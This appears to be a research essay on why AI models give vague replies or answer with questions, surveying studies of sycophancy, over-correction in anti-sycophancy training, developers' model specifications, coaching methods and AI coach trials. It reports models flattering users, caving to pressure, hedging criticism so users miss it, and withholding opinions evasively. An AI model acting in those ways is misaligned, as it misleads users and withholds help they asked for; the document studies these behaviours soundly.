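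Their results provide some evidence that human raters may not have pushed models very hard towards flattery. In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more validating of two replies only slightly more often than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and many pairs were tied. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

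Automated judges may add to that pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring guides that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and used them to train a small Llama model. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when they trained it with guides that played down those values. They had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. It also suggests that the two explanations can overlap. A developer might reward deference to the user's judgment to prevent steering, and end up with a model that avoids saying anything unwelcome.

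### Criticism that people don't notice

An assistant may also hint at criticism without stating it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5, respond when someone mentions a false statement while asking for something else, as when a student asks for study resources about it. In five languages, the models pushed back in 65.3% of replies. Usually, fewer than half of those replies said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of all replies, the models mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, often putting the affirmation first.

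The researchers then ran a study with 300 people. They found that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct a false belief, and that people can interpret a reply that pushes back as neutral or even supportive.

This matters for questions because an assistant can use one as a gentle hint. "How might your boss read the second paragraph?" is much better than "How do you feel about it?" because it points to the problem. But the user may take it as a general prompt to think about tone and never realise that the assistant expects the email to cause trouble. The study looked at factual errors, mostly in statements, so it doesn't measure how often people miss a hint in a question. Still, a user who asked for an opinion should get it in plain words, even if a question follows.

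### Does training against sycophancy make models evasive?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often a model takes no position before and after it is trained against sycophancy. Several studies that looked for other side effects show that this training can over-correct in some way.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user questioned it without giving a reason. They wanted to know whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given good evidence. For example, a model that had named Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto should change its answer when given a note saying that Max Bruch wrote it.

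The training worked in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those, the model also became less likely to correct its mistakes under at least one way of presenting the evidence, though sometimes only slightly. In one of the worst cases, a Llama model gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted good evidence 49 to 54 points less often. Training the models on both skills together reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

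These models had become stubborn, which is different from being evasive. A stubborn model keeps insisting that Tchaikovsky wrote the concerto, whereas an evasive one asks who the user thinks wrote it. Ma and colleagues scored whether answers changed, so their results can't show whether any model became more evasive.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar pattern across existing models. Models that deferred less to users were also less likely to revise their answers in response to other information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models.

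Making a model less sycophantic can also make it agree less when agreement is warranted. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it replies, to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model disagree more. Before the change, the model would agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The change sharply reduced this kind of agreement, but it also made the model 20% less likely to agree with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan told the model to begin with yes or no, which left little room for an evasive reply.

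Some of these side effects may come from how researchers run the tests. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, also used activation steering and found a setting that stopped a small Qwen model from abandoning correct answers under pressure. The same setting cut the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. But the model had to answer without reasoning first. In a separate test without steering, the same model corrected 12% of its wrong answers after a challenge when limited to a short reply, and 43% when allowed a long one. With long replies, the tendencies to cave in and to self-correct no longer seemed to share a signal inside the model. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so they may suffer less from this trade-off.

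### Newer models and "right?"

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides the best evidence of change over time. It tested 106 models released over about four years. Each model answered only "yes" or "no" to questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Parikh compared "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?"

In five of the six model families, older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", and newer ones tended to agree less. Among OpenAI's models, the effect went from 4 points more agreement in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 28 points less in GPT-6.1 Sol. Training may have made newer models wary of requests for approval, though Parikh doesn't identify the cause. The trend didn't appear with every wording. When the question was "Should I go with Luna?", adding "right?" made both old and new models agree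 less.

The newer models were still susceptible to pressure and seem to have learned only to resist a particular phrase. Almost every model agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the confident version. If the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

Parikh can't tell whether a model that says "no" disagrees or is refusing to give an opinion. One set of results suggests some reluctance to choose. Parikh asked about each option in turn, so when the question gave both cats' names, a model that always picked one would say yes half of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes 56% of the time, but the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 2% of the time. Endorsing neither option may be sensible for cats' names, where neither is really better, but it would be less helpful for someone choosing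 between two jobs who has explained what they want.

These are two models from different companies, so the comparison isn't evidence about training. To test the effect of training, researchers could take two copies of the same model and train only one against sycophancy. They could then show both copies good and bad emails, ask "What do you think of this?" and use Li and colleagues' four labels to count the replies that take no position. Over-correction would make the trained copy vaguer, especially about emails that are probably good. If training instead reduced vague replies to the bad emails, sycophancy would better explain those replies.

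### What developers tell their models

Sometimes the cause is simpler, and the model asks a question because the developer told it to. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT should help people reason about high-stakes personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons rather than giving a verdict. The usual argument for such a rule is that it respects the person's autonomy. An empty question doesn't satisfy the whole rule, because weighing pros and cons requires saying something about them. But a model could learn to withhold a verdict more thoroughly than it learns the rest, as can happen with tutors instructed never to give the answer. It could also apply the rule to an email, which the rule was never meant to cover.

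A few months before this announcement, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would change the model's training and instructions to reduce sycophancy. Over-correction is therefore plausible, but OpenAI's explanation was about excessive support and included no measurement of whether the changes made ChatGPT more evasive.

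OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document of general rules for how its models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including "Don't be sycophantic" and an instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Under that version, the assistant should attempt most requests and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong guess would cause too much trouble. This is a good rule against needless questions. Another rule is to assume an objective point of view, which might lead a cautious model to have no view at all.

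In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Like the value-of-information rule, this instruction ties a question to what the assistant will do next. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, the problem in the vaccine example.

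Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) treats a wishy-washy answer as a fault when caution isn't needed, and says that Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Claude may keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, but it can say openly that it is declining to answer. "I'd rather not take a side on this" is more honest than "What do you think?", because the user knows that no opinion is coming and can look for one elsewhere. The constitution also puts honesty among the ethical requirements that rank above helpfulness, so Claude shouldn't become vague just to make a conversation more pleasant.

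These documents describe what the companies want, and their models don't always comply. OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already behave this way. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow it, using 596 prompts. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts cover 225 separate points, an average of fewer than three per point, and the results don't include a score for evasiveness. OpenAI could add one by having the model give an opinion on user work with an obvious flaw and checking whether it mentions the flaw.

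## Coaching, advice and respect for autonomy

Coaches often answer a question with another question because they think people make better decisions, and are more likely to act on them, when they reach those decisions themselves. An AI coach that asks "What do you think?" may be imitating this approach, but human coaches and counsellors also have room to give advice.

### Where coaches get their questions

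Much of the style goes back to the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who began developing a non-directive form of therapy in the 1940s. Rogers believed that people have vast resources within themselves for understanding and changing their lives, so the therapist offers acceptance, honesty and empathy, and the client finds the way forward. This makes sense if the client wants to know why they keep falling out with their father, since they have nearly all of the relevant information, but less sense if they want to know how a pension works, which they may need someone to explain.

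Business coaches got a similar approach partly from sport. In the late 1970s the tennis coach Alan Fine worked with Graham Alexander and John Whitmore on what became the GROW model, which companies used widely from the late 1980s. The coach asks what the client wants (goal), how things stand now (reality), what they could do (options) and what they will do next (way forward). A good coach uses each answer to choose the next question, but anyone can recite the four questions without listening. "What are your options?" is empty if the coach knows a good option the client has missed and doesn't mention it.

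Motivational interviewing is a way of helping people change their behaviour, such as how much they drink. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes it as a Rogerian style of conversation combined with techniques for moving towards a goal. Counsellors ask clients for their own reasons to change because, according to *Motivational Interviewing*, people are more likely to accept and act on opinions they voice themselves. For example, a counsellor might ask a client to rate from zero to ten how important it is to them to drink less. If the client says five, the counsellor asks why they didn't say three, and the client has to argue for drinking less.

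Motivational interviewers also give information. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* describes elicit-provide-elicit, in which the counsellor asks what the patient knows and wants to know, gives a few key facts, then asks what the patient thinks of them. *Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States* advises doctors to ask parents' permission before explaining how a vaccine works, and then to address their specific concerns.

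Motivational interviewing allows advice too. The coding rules in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) distinguish between persuading, persuading with permission and giving information neutrally. Persuasion counts as permitted if the counsellor asks first or makes clear that the client is free to ignore the advice. Someone who asks "Should I take this job?" has already given permission, so an assistant that responds by asking about their feelings is less forthcoming than the method requires.

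### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that could play the therapist in a conversation without any knowledge of the subject. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them and rearranged the pieces into a reply. One rule could find "I am" and turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The same rule would turn "I am a bridge" into "How long have you been a bridge?" If the program found no keyword, it could reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

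ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist. Weizenbaum chose this kind of conversation because it is one of the few in which one side can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has some purpose in asking.

ELIZA had no knowledge to withhold, so its questions were not empty in the sense used here. "Please go on" was about the best it could do. A current language model can compare two salaries, point out a bad clause in a contract and explain how notice periods work. If it says "Please go on" to someone who has just described a job offer in full, the user misses out on help that was available.

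### The argument from autonomy

Some developers tell their assistants not to give verdicts on personal decisions, and the usual reason is respect for the user's autonomy. The argument can be put like this:

1. The choice belongs to the user.
2. An assistant that gives its view may sway the user more than it should, and may sway a great many people in the same direction.
3. Therefore, the assistant should ask questions and not give its view.

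Almost everyone agrees that the choice belongs to the user, but that doesn't mean the user should have to choose without help. A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation because the patient decides whether to have it.

There is good evidence that assistants influence people. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% said they had followed even high-stakes advice. Yet the well-being of people who had discussed personal issues had improved no more than the control group's.

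This shows influence, but not necessarily undue influence. Some of the advice was probably good, and people reported their own behaviour, so they may have overstated how often they followed it. More worryingly, they were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. However, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. If people do pay attention to reasons, an assistant can reduce the danger by giving reasons for its views, so that users can reject bad arguments.

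The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that questions don't sway people, but motivational interviewers use them for that purpose. Asking why someone didn't choose a lower number produces arguments for only one side, and the client may not notice the push because the arguments are their own. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* recommends less of this when the right choice depends on the patient's preferences. An opinion that the user can see and dispute may be less manipulative than a series of leading questions.

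This objection doesn't apply to empty questions, because they don't lead the user toward a particular choice. But they do leave the user without facts that matter to the choice. If someone accepts a job without realising how little they will earn for the extra hours, the assistant hasn't protected their autonomy by not telling them. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) found that people preparing to negotiate cared about controlling when and how they got guidance. Some preferred a handbook to an AI coach because it put all the information in their own hands. One compared this to having a printed map instead of Google Maps.

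### A job offer

Suppose someone earns 50,000 a year for a 40-hour week and has no commute. They have an offer of 57,500 for the same hours, but they would spend ten hours a week commuting. They describe this to an assistant and ask, "Should I take it?"

Over 50 working weeks, the current job takes 2,000 hours and pays 25 an hour. Counting travel, the new one takes 2,500 hours and pays 23 an hour. The person would get an extra 7,500 for 500 hours of travel, or 15 an hour.

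The fall from 25 to 23 isn't enough to decide the matter. Someone who badly needs money might happily give up another 500 hours for 15 each, while someone with a new baby might refuse 40. These figures are also before tax and fares. A season ticket costing 2,500 would reduce the 15 to 10 for each hour on the train.

If the assistant asked, "How do you feel about the offer?", the person would probably say they were torn because they want the money but not the travel. The assistant could have guessed that from the first message, and it would still have to explain the same sum.

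The assistant could instead say, "I wouldn't take it." This answers the question, but the person can't check the reasoning or tell what would change the answer. They may turn down a job that would have suited them if they trust the assistant, and they learn nothing from the answer if they don't.

A better reply would be: "The extra pay comes to about 15 for each hour of travel, and you earn 25 an hour now. On pay and time alone, I'd turn it down. Could you work from home for part of the week?" If each day in the office means two hours of travel, the answer makes a big difference:

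| Days at home per week | Hours of travel per week | Pay per hour given up | Extra pay per hour of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 23.00 | 15.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 23.96 | 18.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 26.14 | 37.50 |

The jobs pay the same per hour with two days at home, and the new one pays more with three. The question passes the value-of-information test because one plausible answer would change the assistant's view. If the person never replies, they still have the calculation.

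They also remain free to disagree. By saying "on pay and time alone", the assistant shows them that its view leaves out other factors, and they may know that their current boss is unbearable or that the new job has better prospects. If they had only asked for help thinking the offer through, the assistant could leave out its view and still give them the arithmetic.

### Dependence, missing context and scale

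A defender of asking questions might still worry that, over time, people who get a clear view whenever they want one may stop practising judgment or talking to friends. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. They found that seeking advice from an AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people, and that changes in how close people felt to the AI and how useful they thought it was came more from repeated use than from personalisation. If repeated use causes dependence, a coach that only asks questions could create it too, and may take more of the user's time to reach the same conclusion.

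Still, the worry is reasonable, and the reply about the job partly addresses it. Someone who has seen how to work out extra pay per hour of travel can do it alone for the next offer. If a user wants an assistant's opinion on every text message, the assistant could also first ask what they would send, as long as it then responds to what they wrote.

Missing context is a better reason for asking questions. The assistant knows only what the user has typed, and a user may leave out the most important fact because it is painful or seems obvious. An assistant that gives a confident verdict after one paragraph will sometimes be badly wrong. It should ask for the missing information specifically. "How do you feel about it?" might reveal that the user has an awful boss, but "Is there anything besides the pay that makes you want to leave?" is much more likely to. The assistant should also not withhold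 a calculation it can already do just because other context is missing.

The hardest point to answer is that one assistant may advise millions of people. A friend who cares too much about money gives slightly bad advice to a few people, and other friends have other biases. If a million users asked the same model about job offers, and a small bias towards higher pay changed the decisions of 2% of them, it would move 20,000 people in the same direction. None of them could detect the bias from their own conversation.

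Showing the working reduces this risk because people can apply their own values to it. One user will think 15 an hour is plenty, and another will think it is an insult. Showing the working doesn't eliminate the risk, since the model has still encouraged all of them to think about their time in terms of money. But a coach that asks everyone how they feel also has a uniform influence, because it encourages all of them to decide by their feelings. For a vote or a divisive political question, the risk may be serious enough that an assistant should keep its view to itself and say that it is doing so. It can still explain what each side proposes.

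### Trials of AI coaches

The best-known trial of an AI coach tested Vici, a scripted chatbot with no language model, on students at a British business school (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*). Each student chose two goals, such as an average mark of 75%. Vici asked how important and feasible the goals were, helped the student commit to actions, then checked on their progress and asked what had got in the way. In an earlier trial at the same school, students had six one-hour sessions with professional human coaches.

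The students rated their own success over ten months, and the researchers multiplied these ratings by how difficult the students said the goals were. All the groups started with average scores between about 26 and 28. Both coached groups finished at about 41, while the two control groups finished at 38 and 35.

So a script that mostly asked questions seems to have done about as well as human coaches. However, the comparison is between two separate trials, and one ran into the first months of the pandemic. It also includes only students who completed all eight surveys, which was 94 of the 105 with a human coach but 75 of the 134 with Vici. Those who gave up on Vici may have made less progress.

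Vici's questions weren't empty, because only the students knew what they wanted and what they had done that month, and Vici recorded their answers and returned to them later. Writing down a goal and reporting progress on it can help even if the coach knows nothing about the subject.

A newer trial had a less encouraging result. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed conversations from a four-day programme that helped young adults reflect on their careers. Some talked with a GPT-4o coach, while others answered nearly the same questions on a form that never replied. In the larger of two studies, which 224 people completed, those with the coach ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. They were also a little more flexible, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers. Some career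 plans deserve doubt, but the programme was meant to help people settle on one.

In that study, the coach's instructions were to ask open-ended and "gently challenging" questions, and they didn't mention advice. The coach asked an open question in 79% of its messages, praised the user in 52%, gave advice in 8% and challenged the user in only 1.2%. One participant wrote that the programme "didn't really teach me new methods or provide any resources". An earlier version of the instructions included offering suggestions, and with that version the coach gave advice in 20% of its messages. A different group of people used the earlier version, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

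The coach also repeated itself when people hesitated. In one exchange, which Nepal and colleagues paraphrase, it asked whether seeking advice from people or applying widely would work better for finding a better-paid job. The participant said a combination of both. The coach agreed, then asked which felt like the right next step, and the participant replied, "I guess reaching out first, maybe next week." A combination was a good answer, and the coach could have helped the participant plan how to do both instead of pressing for an unnecessary choice.

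About 15% of the replies to the coach's requests for a decision didn't contain one, and the coach almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but it was usually worded less firmly than other commitments. People who were asked to decide more often reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. The requests may not have caused the doubt, since indecisive people get asked more often, and the link wasn't statistically significant in the smaller study. The link is still a good reason for a coach to try something else after one failed question.

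*Bloom* (2025) tested a language-model coach for exercise. Users said its supportive tone made them enjoy exercise more and feel more confident about it, but in the short term they weren't much more active than people who used the app without the language model.

### Asking only, telling only, or both

*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared these styles using five health coaches built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One was directive and gave solutions straight away. Two were interrogative and asked many questions before recommending anything. The other two were facilitative. They guided people towards their own solutions, but also made timely recommendations, asked for feedback on them and ended the conversation at a natural point. Thirty-one people talked to all five coaches about a problem such as poor sleep, then ranked them.

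| Style | Users who ranked the coach first or second | Conversations the user cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative (two coaches) | 61% and 58% | 16–19% |
| Directive (one coach) | 42% | 26% |
| Interrogative (two coaches) | 35% and 3% | 58–71% |

One participant said that all the open-ended questions made the conversation feel "one sided". Another had to bring the coach back to the original topic. But someone else liked how quickly a coach moved to solutions, and some people preferred the directive coach to all the others.

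The study measured what people liked after one short conversation, not whether they slept better. The interrogative coaches' questions weren't necessarily empty, because the coaches could use the answers in their recommendations. But the ranking suggests that people dislike waiting too long for help, even if the questions have a purpose. Professional coaches seem to agree that help should come eventually. Srinivas and colleagues interviewed 11 coaches before the study, whose advice included both learning about the client's situation and giving relevant, practical recommendations.

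### Language models as counsellors

Studies that compare language models with therapists have mostly found that the models give too much advice. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024), GPT-4 offered solutions 31.9% more often than average human therapists and asked about the client's experiences 14.2% less often. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) found that human peer counsellors asked well-crafted open-ended questions throughout a session, whereas clients had to interrupt the model to give it feedback.

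Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave 17 therapists and several chatbots the same two scripts, one about a relationship and one about depression. On average, the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions and asked for specific details 3.4 times, while the therapists made 3.0 suggestions and asked for details 6.6 times. The chatbots also wrote more than three times as many words.

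Those chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, but somewhat newer models had the same habit. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026), four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, advised simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. The models wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the people they advised. All four sometimes started solving problems before finding out what the situation was, and Mistral Medium did so about four times per conversation. The study used only seven simulated people, and another language model did the scoring, so real carers might have judged the replies differently.

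Models can do better with suitable instructions. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that with prompting alone, models matched trained therapists at motivational interviewing and exceeded them in some respects. This result concerns how well the replies fit the method and doesn't show whether patients drank less.

These findings don't support empty questions. The therapists asked for specific details about the client's problem, which they could use in their next reply. Someone who has just heard that their mother has dementia may need to talk before they can take in a list of care options, but the person with the job offer has already supplied the relevant figures and asked for a view. If a developer reads that chatbots give too much advice and tells an assistant to ask open-ended questions everywhere, the assistant would become less useful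 to the person with the job offer, even though it would respond better to the person whose mother has dementia.

### Coaching and teaching

The coaching trials are also not evidence about how to teach. Vici's students chose their own goals, and a coach could help them without having an opinion about those goals. A pupil who writes 3/4 + 1/6 = 4/10 is wrong whatever their goals are, and Rogers's belief in people's inner resources gives no reason to expect that they will work out common denominators through introspection.

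Coaching trials also measure different outcomes, mostly how people rate their progress, how committed they are and whether they liked the coach. Pupils can feel that they are doing well and still fail the test. The principle that people become more committed to what they say themselves could also cause trouble in a classroom. If it holds for fractions, asking a pupil to defend a wrong answer of 4/10 may make the pupil more attached to it, although none of these studies tested this.

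The evidence on teaching doesn't carry over to advice very well either. A tutor can have good reason to let a pupil struggle with a sum, because the pupil will need to do it alone later. The person with the job offer needs to make a good decision by Friday, and making them work out the hourly pay only helps if they want the practice.

Many requests involve both a personal decision and a factual question. Someone training for a first marathon has to decide how much the race matters to them, and a coach can help by asking questions. They also need to know how quickly they can safely increase their mileage, and a coach who knows the answer should tell them before they get injured.
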